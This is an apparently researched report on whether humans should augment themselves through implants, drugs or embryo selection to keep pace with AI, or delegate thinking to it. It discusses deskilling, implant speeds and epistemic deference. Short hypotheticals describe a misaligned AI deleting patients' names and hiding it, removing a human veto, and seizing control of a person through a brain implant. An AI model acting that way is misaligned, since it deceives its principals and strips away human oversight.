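# Whether humans must augment themselves alongside AI or can safely delegate thinking to it

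## The question and its terms

As AI systems match people's reasoning in more fields, people disagree about what they should do with their own minds. Some argue that humans must improve their own abilities, through brain implants, drugs or close work with machines, or lose their say in events. Others think people can hand most of their thinking to AI under certain conditions. Still others consider the reliance itself the danger, however well the machines perform. The dispute draws on computer science, psychology, economics and medicine, and parts of it are much older than computers.

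Medicine offers a typical case. Benjamin Popokh, a student at University of Texas Southwestern, was on a clinical rotation when his professors asked the class to work through a case with AI tools, including ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a medical language model that is free for health professionals. Each tool correctly diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs. In Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025), Popokh worries that such tools will erode his ability to diagnose on his own.

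Nothing went wrong in that classroom. But will Popokh be able to find a clot without AI ten years from now? Did the students add anything to the answer, or would the chatbots have done as well without them? If he loses the skill and his judgement adds nothing, does that matter as long as patients get the right diagnosis? Experiments can partly answer the first two questions. The third also depends on how far people can trust the machine, and on who ends up in control if people cannot check it.

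The worry about skill is that people don't learn to do what AI does for them, which BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) illustrates with chest pain. Of about 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A doctor must therefore start by listing several possible explanations and ranking them. If AI drafts that list every time, the trainee practices comparing and approving lists but never making one. The habit may already be common. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) cites a figure that 65% of doctors have reportedly used OpenEvidence, an AI tool.

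### An old dispute

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of about 360 BC, the god Theuth presents his invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his invention's effects because he is fond of it. He expects people who rely on writing to stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful. He also expects them to read many things without instruction, and so to seem to know what they do not know. People now raise both concerns about AI, and the worry that its users will lose practice is separate from the worry that they will misjudge their own knowledge.

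Few people now think that writing left humanity worse at thinking. That is some comfort, but the precedent is imperfect. Plato's Socrates also objects that a text only repeats itself when you question it, whereas a chatbot answers the question and will do the next piece of reasoning too.

By 1960 machines could do a little reasoning. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported a small study of his own working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a comparable form. At one point he calculated for several hours, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the clerical work in between. People would also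 handle the rare situations that no program covered.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also observed that in the large automated systems of his day, the remaining operators mostly did jobs that nobody had managed to automate, and helped the machine more than it helped them.

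The engineer Douglas Engelbart foresaw no such end point. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) laid out a research programme to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He thought the programme urgent because the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population and output. He described an architect who works at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches, looks and revises, while the clerk draws the excavation and computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also considered how a worse tool would limit people. He fastened a pencil to a brick, found that writing became slower, clumsier and more tiring, and asked what sort of civilisation would have developed with nothing better to write with.

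The journalist John Markoff sees the start of a lasting split in this period. *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) describes two laboratories on either side of Stanford University. One was Engelbart's, and the other was John McCarthy's. McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and wanted to build a machine with all the capabilities of a human. The Pentagon paid for both laboratories. Markoff concedes that the two visions overlap, since a tool that makes each worker more capable may also reduce the number of workers needed.

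### Enhancement, assistance and delegation

Engelbart's word "augmentation" has since caused some confusion. He used it to mean making a whole system more intelligent, made up of a trained person together with language, methods and tools. He said he was not trying to raise "native human intelligence", and he doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. But he also accepted that some research settings might allow special drugs, which act on the person and not on the tools. The word is still used in different senses. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article on AI and physicians, uses it for clinical work with AI assistance, as opposed to automation. People who want to augment humans to keep up with AI often have brain implants in mind.

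The same word serves for both because in both cases somebody ends up able to do more. They still need separate names. *Human enhancement* changes the person's own body or brain, by implant, drug, stimulation or genetics. *Assisted thinking* is the use of AI as a tool while the person still does the reasoning and makes the choice. A student who takes a stimulant before an exam is trying enhancement, and one who asks a chatbot to find holes in her draft diagnosis is getting assistance. *Augmentation* covers the two together. The difference shows when the AI service goes down, because an enhanced memory stays with its owner and an assistant does not. (An implant that links the brain to an outside AI system would fall awkwardly between them: the brain has changed, but some of the reasoning happens elsewhere.)

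*Delegation* means letting an AI system do the reasoning or make the choice, and accepting the result. People can use the same software to delegate or to assist their own thinking, and the finished work may look identical. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human capability, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) give the example of a strategy draft, which can be novel and useful whether its writer reworked the AI's proposals or took the first response.

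Engelbart's analysis of an ordinary memo suggests a way to tell augmentation from delegation. He lists the jobs involved, such as planning, composing and distributing, and adds an "executive" capability, which decides which of these jobs to do, when and how. Someone who gives away the typing but keeps the executive part has an assistant, while someone who gives away the planning and selecting has delegated, even if she signs the memo. Popokh's class could have been doing either, depending on whether the students reasoned their way to the clot and then compared their conclusions with the chatbots' answers, or read it off the screen.

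### Skill, judgement and alignment

*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head to reduce mental effort. A shopping list is a harmless example. Riva and colleagues see the risk specifically in offloading that removes the practice through which people build a skill. A medical trainee loses little by having software type up her notes, but if it also lists the possible diagnoses, she loses the practice that would have taught her to list them herself.

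In this report, *deskilling* means the loss of a person's skill through lack of practice. For example, a radiologist is deskilled if, after years of reading scans with AI markings, she misses fractures that she would once have seen. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with another sense of the word, a fall in the skill that a task requires. An automatic gearbox lowers the skill that driving requires, but a driver is deskilled in this report's sense only if she forgets how to use a clutch.

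*Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that teaches it, as with the trainee who has never drawn up her own list. Natali (2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing deskilling, never-skilling and a third risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn bad habits from an AI's errors. The same article points out that expertise is uneven. A doctor with long general experience may know little about an unusual condition, so the risks learners face may continue after training.

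Deskilling and never-skilling both appear in *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does a task with no AI available. A before-and-after comparison can reveal deskilling but not never-skilling, because a person who never acquired a skill has no earlier level to fall from. To detect never-skilling, researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI, and such groups will become harder to find.

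*Human judgement* means deciding what matters, how to weigh outcomes, and whether a proposed answer is good. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that people use the term for two different things without separating them. One is setting preferences, such as deciding how much added risk of bleeding is acceptable from a drug that treats a clot. The other is verification, such as noticing that a scan does not fit a chatbot's diagnosis. In their view, offloading does not obviously weaken the capacity to set preferences, but verification is the sort of skill that fades without practice. So even if machines always need people to tell them what people want, those people might not be able to tell whether they had got it. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together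 do better than either alone.

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its principals, the people it acts for, intend. If a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list, an aligned system might find unused operating slots, whereas a misaligned one might delete patients' names. Greater ability would only make the misaligned system better at hiding the deletions.

### What the machines can do

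Licklider gave computers "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. That was sensible in 1960, but this kind of argument becomes outdated as the machines improve. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year, as Margondai and colleagues recount.

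METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a figure of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.

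AI systems have improved quickly even on puzzles designed to be hard for them. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues counted novel reasoning among the lasting human advantages, partly because AI systems had scored under 5% on the ARC-AGI-2 test at its release in 2025. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every environment, the best system scored about 0.5% at the release in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had reached 62.7% under standard conditions.

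These systems are still not dependable. A reanalysis of METR's data, cited by Margondai and colleagues, estimates that the tasks AI systems can complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those they can complete half the time. Robots complete only 12% of real household tasks, according to the same review. People can still argue for human involvement on grounds of reliability or alignment, but they can no longer assume that machines are unable to reason.

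### The positions and the evidence

Those who would *enhance to keep up* accept that AI will outthink people as they now are, and conclude that people must change. The best-known venture of this sort is Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink. According to Markoff, Musk argues that a direct link between brain and machine would let humans control AI systems. Markoff finds this naive, since such a link carries influence in both directions. Enhancement would also have to arrive in time and go far enough, because a modest gain in human ability would be little use against a system that improves every few months.

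Those who would *delegate under conditions* reply that people can benefit from a system without matching its abilities, just as patients benefit from surgeons. Large-scale delegation involves a trust handoff, in which AI systems become able to seriously harm us if they choose to, and a decision handoff, in which they make the decisions in practice, even if a human still formally approves them. For delegation to be safe, the systems would have to be aligned, people would need good grounds for believing that they are, and somebody would have to say what happens if that belief turns out to be wrong.

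The case for *limiting reliance* rests on the risk of *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence through many small steps of reliance, each reasonable by itself. It does not depend on the machines being hostile or mistaken. Markoff, who takes this position, wants a clear line between human and machine, interfaces that people can remove, and a habit of verifying without ever trusting. The position's weakness is that if human checking adds nothing to a diagnosis, or makes it worse, patients bear the burden of keeping doctors in practice.

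No single kind of study can decide between these positions. Riva and colleagues, whose work had some support from a consultancy engagement with Ernst & Young, distinguish what individuals can do, what an organisation can do, and what people and AI achieve jointly. Joint performance can rise while human ability falls, so higher output doesn't show whether a firm's staff have become more or less capable. Finding out requires testing them without AI. The timing of the test also limits what its result can mean. In one experiment they review, 52 programmers took a quiz straight after a 35-minute task. The result bears on what they learned that day, but hardly at all on how ten years of AI use affects an expert. Another experiment tested 133 patent lawyers without AI after three months, which is a better interval, but it covered only one profession.

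Testing whether human judgement adds anything requires a different design, which compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The result holds only for the AI available at the time. Workplace records cover longer periods and real stakes, but the people who take up AI may differ from those who do not. Surveys mostly record what people believe about their own thinking. The history of earlier machines offers decades of experience, but the analogy with AI may not hold. A mathematical model can show that a harm is possible, but not that it is happening. The data on skill loss in medicine are still few and often seem to contradict each other, according to an article in JMIR, a medical journal. Nearly all of these studies leave out alignment. An experiment might show that doctors add nothing to an AI's diagnoses without showing how the system would behave once no doctor could check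 it.

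## Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI

Some people who expect AI to outthink humans would respond by enhancing everybody's abilities. They hope that with an implant, a drug or better genes, people could still follow what AI systems were doing and overrule them when it mattered. For example, if doctors could no longer check an AI's diagnoses, one remedy would be to make the doctors more capable.

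### The merge argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over time, influence goes to whoever is best at reasoning, planning and persuading.
2. AI systems are improving at all of these and will pass people as they now are.
3. Nobody will be able to stop that for good.
4. So people will keep their influence only if their own abilities rise too.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that people should invest in brain implants. Most of the dispute is about whether any technology could raise human ability enough in time. The first premise is also doubtful, since shareholders keep some control over managers who understand the business far better than they do.

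The physicist Stephen Hawking told a German magazine in 2001 that people should improve themselves genetically and connect their brains directly to computers, so that machines would not take over. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading advocate of merging with machines, published a reply. According to a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to AI risk, Kurzweil supported the brain connection but thought it would keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades.

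Elon Musk is more hopeful. He imagines AI as a third layer of the brain, on top of the older structures that produce hunger and fear and the cortex, which does most of the deliberate thinking. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, quotes what he told the writer Tim Urban in 2017: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban takes this to mean that when your AI solves a problem, you will feel that you solved it. But a person who accepts the third layer's answers has still delegated the reasoning, even if it feels like her own, and she has also lost the usual sign that something else did it.

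Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI had better be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", the small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. He used "merge" broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought phones and search engines had already started it. In that sense, people can merge without gaining any ability. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with Altman's statement of May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

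Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the argument a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wrote that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government can police every small group with a few graphics chips. "No combination of humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own against such an AI. He called brain-computer interfaces "a first natural step", because they would cut the time it takes a person and a machine to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps would be biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading minds to computers. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to writing that treats such a merge as inevitable. The objection bears on the third premise, since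 a merge is less urgent if governments can slow AI down.

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum essay, concludes that "there is no good outcome (for us) without humans themselves also becoming super intelligent." Unusually for this argument, it gives a timeline. Its writer expected the necessary technology to take about 15 years and humans to lose control of AI in about six. On those estimates, the technology would arrive about nine years too late unless people sped up its development or delayed the loss of control.

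Investors have since funded the idea. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, announced $252 million in first-round funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory, for *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that a device which helps people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI being AI that matches people in every area). OpenAI gave a milder reason for investing in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), saying that brain interfaces will offer a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, which could be true even if AI far surpasses people.

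### The horse and the car

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, flatly reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep pace with it. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the task to building a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. Somebody could in principle build one, they say, but nobody could have done so with the technology of 1908, when Ford began selling the Model T, even with a twenty-year start on the carmakers.

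They think implants would also face tough competition from screens, which already deliver information at a rate that suits the brain, and from keyboards, which are good at getting information out. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, in a format that neuroscientists are a long way from decoding. Even if people did learn to run ten computers at once by thought, an AI could run a million.

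The comparison with horses and cars is sound as a point about the order in which inventions arrive, but weaker as a prediction. Horses couldn't influence whether cars were built, whereas people could slow AI down, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

In a 2005 book, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis made a different objection. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, the electronic part of a human-machine hybrid could have so much more processing power than the biological part that the hybrid would barely differ from a pure AI. Suppose that the two parts start out contributing equally and only the electronic part improves. After its contribution has doubled *n* times, the biological share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is about 3% after five doublings and about 0.1% after ten. The hybrid can therefore keep pace with other AI systems only if its electronic part keeps improving, but then the biological part does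 almost none of the thinking.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of enhanced humans to predominate and counts the result as human anyway. That won't satisfy someone who wants people like those alive today to keep a say in events. A better reply is that a small part can steer a large one. *We have to Upgrade* suggests that people might become something like the amygdala, a small brain structure involved in emotion, of a much larger artificial cortex. Niplav doubts the parallel. A person and a misaligned AI would be rival planners with different goals, one much cleverer than the other, unlike a person's emotions and cortex. Such an AI would have good reason to get rid of the human veto. Steering therefore works only if the AI is already aligned, in which case it is unclear why anyone needs to be wired to it.

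A mild version of de Garis's hybrid already exists. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that in October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a trial participant who cannot speak. He can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, another Musk company's AI, carries it out on the computer by itself. This is a great help to a man who cannot use a voice assistant, but he is still delegating the task, as he would be if he typed it.

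Niplav also thinks that merging mostly amounts to faster interaction, which gives people a one-off advantage. If an implant doubles a supervisor's speed, the advantage is gone once the AI's speed has doubled too. If AI ability doubles every *T* months, multiplying human ability by *m* gives people *T* × log₂(*m*) months. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete gives a rough value for *T*. It has doubled about eight times in the three years or so since GPT-4, or once every four to five months. At this pace, making people twice as capable would give them under five months, and ten times as capable about fifteen. (Task length is only a stand-in for ability, and the trend may slow.) A person in the loop may also hold the AI back. Teams of people and machines beat the best machines at chess for some years, but niplav expects the human to become the bottleneck, and AI-only systems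 to win, once an AI is better than its partner at most of a task.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the bottleneck into a small model. The brain has a fixed processing capacity, Φ_H. Kitamura assumes that any processing which makes a person's consent real must happen in the brain, and that the flow of information between brain and machine, I_flow, cannot exceed Φ_H. The amount of real consenting that a person with an implant can do is then

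I = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H),

where *g* rises with both quantities. The right-hand side is a constant. A more powerful machine does not raise it, and an AI that improves exponentially passes it sooner or later. Kitamura's way out is to add brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the biological capacity itself at some risk to the person's identity. The model sets no limit on organoids only because it assumes that engineers can keep making them bigger. Its ceiling on implants is an assumption as well, though a more plausible one. What limits a manager who must approve a hundred plans a day is the time it takes to think about them, and a faster connection does not change that.

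### What brain implants can do

All the current trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with conditions such as paralysis or severe speech impairment. These trials can show how much of an ordinary ability an implant restores, but not whether it would make a healthy person better at thinking.

The speech implants use electrodes to record neurons in the brain area that controls the muscles of speech. When the participant tries to speak, software turns the recorded activity into words. Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, has the longest documented home use. Over nearly two years, he used his 256-electrode implant for more than 3,800 hours and communicated close to two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute, according to UC Davis Health (2026).

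On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant with ALS in its speech trial, VOICE, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (roughly, "Musk helps ALS patients speak, but he isn't first yet"), compares this with two results that university teams published in 2023. ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, says that Neuralink plans to enrol about six people and that the trial's main measure is harm from the device or the surgery within twelve months. Neuralink has not said what kind of test produced the 75 words, and independent scientists have not reviewed the result.

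Other implants let people type by attempting or imagining finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one from the BrainGate research group. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* collects Neuralink's own figures for another.

| Implant | Participants | Words per minute | Details |
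|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, speech (2023) | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| UC San Francisco, speech (2023) | 1 | 78 | Also drove a speaking face on a screen |
| UC Davis, speech (2023 to 2026) | 1 | 56 on average | Near-daily use at home |
| BrainGate, typing (2026) | 2 | 22 at best | 1.6% of words wrong |
| Neuralink, typing (2026) | Several | Up to 40 | Company's own figures |
| Neuralink, speech (2026) | 1 | 75 | 5.8% of words wrong, first week only |

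The fastest speech implants were about as fast in 2026 as in 2023, but accuracy improved a great deal. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the Stanford implant got nearly one word in four wrong, and Neuralink's got about one in seventeen wrong. One-person trials differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but these show no sign of speed doubling every few months.

The speed of brain implants can also be measured by how well people control a cursor, in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 2017 three people with earlier implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to the Popular Science article *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. By January 2026 several of Neuralink's participants had reached 8 to 10, the average range for people without disabilities using a mouse,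 and one had passed 10. The best implants have therefore become roughly three times as fast in nine years.

The complications so far have mostly been technical. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, the threads that carry the electrodes pulled back from the brain, and only 10 to 15% of the electrodes still worked. In the second patient, 39% did. Neuralink says that after it made corrections, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that none of its 21 participants has had a serious adverse event caused by the device. That is encouraging for people who have lost the use of their hands, but with only 21 participants, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 13% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A healthy office worker would want much stronger evidence of safety before having brain surgery to work faster.

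On 30 October 2026, Musk wrote that output from brain implants "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). An implant can make output faster if muscles are the present limit, because it bypasses them, but not if people can't form their thoughts any faster.

Two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, think the limit is in the mind. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. By the same arithmetic, 75 words per minute is about 6 bits per second, and Neuralink's target of 140, which Tesla North mentions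 in *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), is about 12. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in tasks that need little movement, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold. They therefore expect Musk to communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could also reach by telephone.

The estimate of 10 bits per second covers what people deliberately choose or take in. The nervous system handles far more when somebody catches a ball, so better implants may well allow finer control of a robotic arm. Devices can also collect more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, claims more than 200 in *Clinical Study*. But the extra bits help a person supervise an AI only if they convey decisions, and the evidence suggests that people decide slowly.

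Merge Labs wants to reach far more of the brain with less surgery. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and inserting them deeper can damage tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain. The company hopes to give neurons proteins that make their activity visible to ultrasound, presumably through gene therapy. According to Core Memory, no present gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania says that much scientific risk remains and that the work will probably take many years. Like its rivals, the company will start with patients. Sumner Norman, one of its founders, argues that restoring a function and creating a new one "live on a continuum". That may be true of the hardware, but a patient who regains speech recovers something her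 brain already knew how to do, while the brain has no such template for thinking better than anyone has before.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

One advantage of drugs over implants is that healthy people have taken them in controlled trials. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses and measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, which would take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. It improved recall and sustained attention by about 0.4. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12, and amphetamine showed no reliable effect.

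The benefit may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 people a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit, a puzzle with many possible combinations. On the drugs, people were more motivated and less systematic. They worked longer and made more moves, but their moves were worse and their results did not improve.

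Studies disagree about whether electrical stimulation through the scalp improves thinking. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled the results of single sessions with a weak direct current and found no reliable effect on any mental task. Simonsmeier and colleagues (2018) looked at language and mathematics, and found an improvement of 0.71 standard deviations when people received the current while learning, compared with 0.21 when they received it during the test. The larger figure would be impressive if it held up, but it comes largely from small studies, which are more likely to be published when they find an effect. It also measures only how well people learned particular material. Learning algebra faster is useful, but it would not let someone keep pace with an AI system whose range doubles several times a year.

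### Choosing and editing embryos

Genetic selection could have larger and permanent effects. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested. For each one a laboratory adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score that partly predicts IQ, and the parents implant the embryo with the highest score. Their expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = 15 × E(*n*) × √(R²/2).

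Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, and R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score explains. The formula divides by two because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of a population's genetic variation lies within families.

With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, E(10) is 1.54 and √(0.10/2) is 0.224, so the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.224, or about 5 IQ points. A hundred embryos would raise E(*n*) only to 2.51 and the gain to about 8 points, and very few couples could produce that many.

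The real gain would be smaller. The score partly reflects upbringing, since parents who pass on favourable variants also tend to provide favourable homes. Siblings share a home, so the score predicts differences between them less well than differences between strangers. If it loses a quarter of its predictive strength within families, the 5 points become about 4, and if it loses half they become about 2.6. Some implanted embryos also fail to develop, and then the parents must use their second choice. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, expected a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. They also found that, in 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

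Editing genes could in principle do more, because parents would no longer be limited to the variants they carry. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, and for most of them geneticists don't know which stretch of DNA causes the effect. Editors would have to make hundreds of correct changes in one embryo without damaging anything else. Editing adults wouldn't help much if, as a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* claims, much of the variation in ability arises through early brain development. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) discussed a third method, which is to grow eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells and select over several generations in the laboratory. The gains might be very large, but nobody can yet do this with human cells.

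All three methods produce babies, and a child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn twenty in 2047 and need several more years to become an expert in anything. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every four to five months, it would double more than fifty times before then, though this should not be treated as a forecast. Even if progress became ten times slower tomorrow, there would be about five doublings before the child grew up, or a thirtyfold increase. Gains in IQ and task length can't be compared directly because they are measured on different scales. But 5 IQ points is a third of a standard deviation, less than the usual difference between two siblings.

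On this evidence, the claim that enhanced humans could keep pace with AI looks very weak. The methods that work quickly have small effects, and the ones that might have large effects are slow or don't exist. Enhanced humans could still keep pace if AI development halted for a long time, or if AI systems sped up enhancement research. In the second case, people would already be relying on machines more able than themselves to work on their brains, so the plan would involve a great deal of the delegation it was meant to avoid.

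### Whether smarter humans would help

Enhancing people might help even if they could not keep pace with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think trying to keep up is doomed, but they still want humanity to enhance people because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, defends the same view in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. On this view, enhanced people would only have to be better than today's researchers at problems such as alignment, or at persuading everyone to wait.

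Small gains look better by this standard. If a whole generation gained 5 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from about 0.14% to 0.38%. If progress on alignment depends on a few exceptional people, that increase would matter, but it would require very wide use of embryo selection and take a generation.

Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that helping takes more understanding than harming, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one. He thinks AI systems that cause havoc are likewise easier to build than ones that do good, and that a fatal mistake with the first very powerful system would leave nobody to learn from it. Extra intelligence should therefore help the careful more than the reckless. He also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. He says it would not, and since today's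 level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, raising it would probably help. But his answer is less obvious than he makes it sound, because a less intelligent humanity might never manage to build a dangerous AI, or might take another century to do so.

Enhancement might make people more intelligent without making them wiser. Niplav observes that the researchers who push AI forward are mostly very intelligent already, and that if AI does threaten everyone, their intelligence has not stopped them from building it. Enhancement available to everyone would speed up both their work and work on safety, so the two effects might cancel out. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom also depend on difficult thinking, so more brainpower should improve them. He adds that cleverer researchers would see the danger sooner, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly cleverer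 than themselves. He may be right, but he concedes that people also use their intelligence to defend what they already want to believe. The studies of implants, drugs and embryos measured words per minute, test scores and IQ, and did not test whether anyone became wiser.

Whether enhanced people can be trusted is a separate problem. A wise person may still be selfish, and niplav mentions that greatly enhanced people might become "drunk with power". If only a few can afford the technology, everyone else may end up controlled by an enhanced minority instead of by machines. Benson-Tilsen warns that a minority with sole access could escape society's rules or drift away from its morals, and his case for enhancement depends on making it widely available.

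Implants carry a risk that genes and pills don't. Niplav warns that a misaligned AI with write access to a person's neurons could take control of that person, and that brains did not evolve to resist attacks at this level. Merge Labs wants a device that both reads from and writes to the brain. A device that only reads would avoid the worst of this risk and might even make people more trustworthy. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* imagines American and Chinese leaders using brain readings to prove that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty, which would be valuable even if the device didn't make them smarter.

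Even the modest claim depends on having enough time to develop enhancement. Another commenter on the same essay began a neuroscience doctorate to work on human enhancement, but left after deciding that it was 50 to 75 years away and that advanced AI was much closer. He now thinks an hour of effort can delay AI more than it can speed up enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares also put stopping AI first. They say enhancement is no substitute for a halt to AI research, which unenhanced people would have to arrange.

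## The case for handing decisions to AI, and its conditions

People who can't keep pace with AI may still benefit from handing decisions to it. Whether that is wise depends partly on an older problem in philosophy about what people should do with their own opinion once they know that someone else's is more likely to be right.

### Replacing your own reasons

Suppose a doctor suspects a strained muscle, but a diagnostic system with a better record than hers reports a blood clot in the lungs. She could weigh the report against what she found when she examined the patient, or she could let it replace her own reasons and believe the system. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski recommends the second course, known as preemption, when a human authority knows better. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat AI systems the same way.

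The main argument for preemption rests on track records. Suppose the system is right about clots 90% of the time and the doctor 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases, and the system will be right in about 79% of those. The doctor will therefore be right in 90% of cases if she always follows the system, but only 70% if she overrules it whenever they disagree.

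By the same figures, she would lose useful information if she ignored her own opinion. The system's diagnosis is right about 95% of the time when she agrees with it, against 79% when she disagrees. She should choose the system's diagnosis in both cases, but disagreeing should make her less sure of it, and perhaps lead her to order another scan before giving a drug that can cause bleeding.

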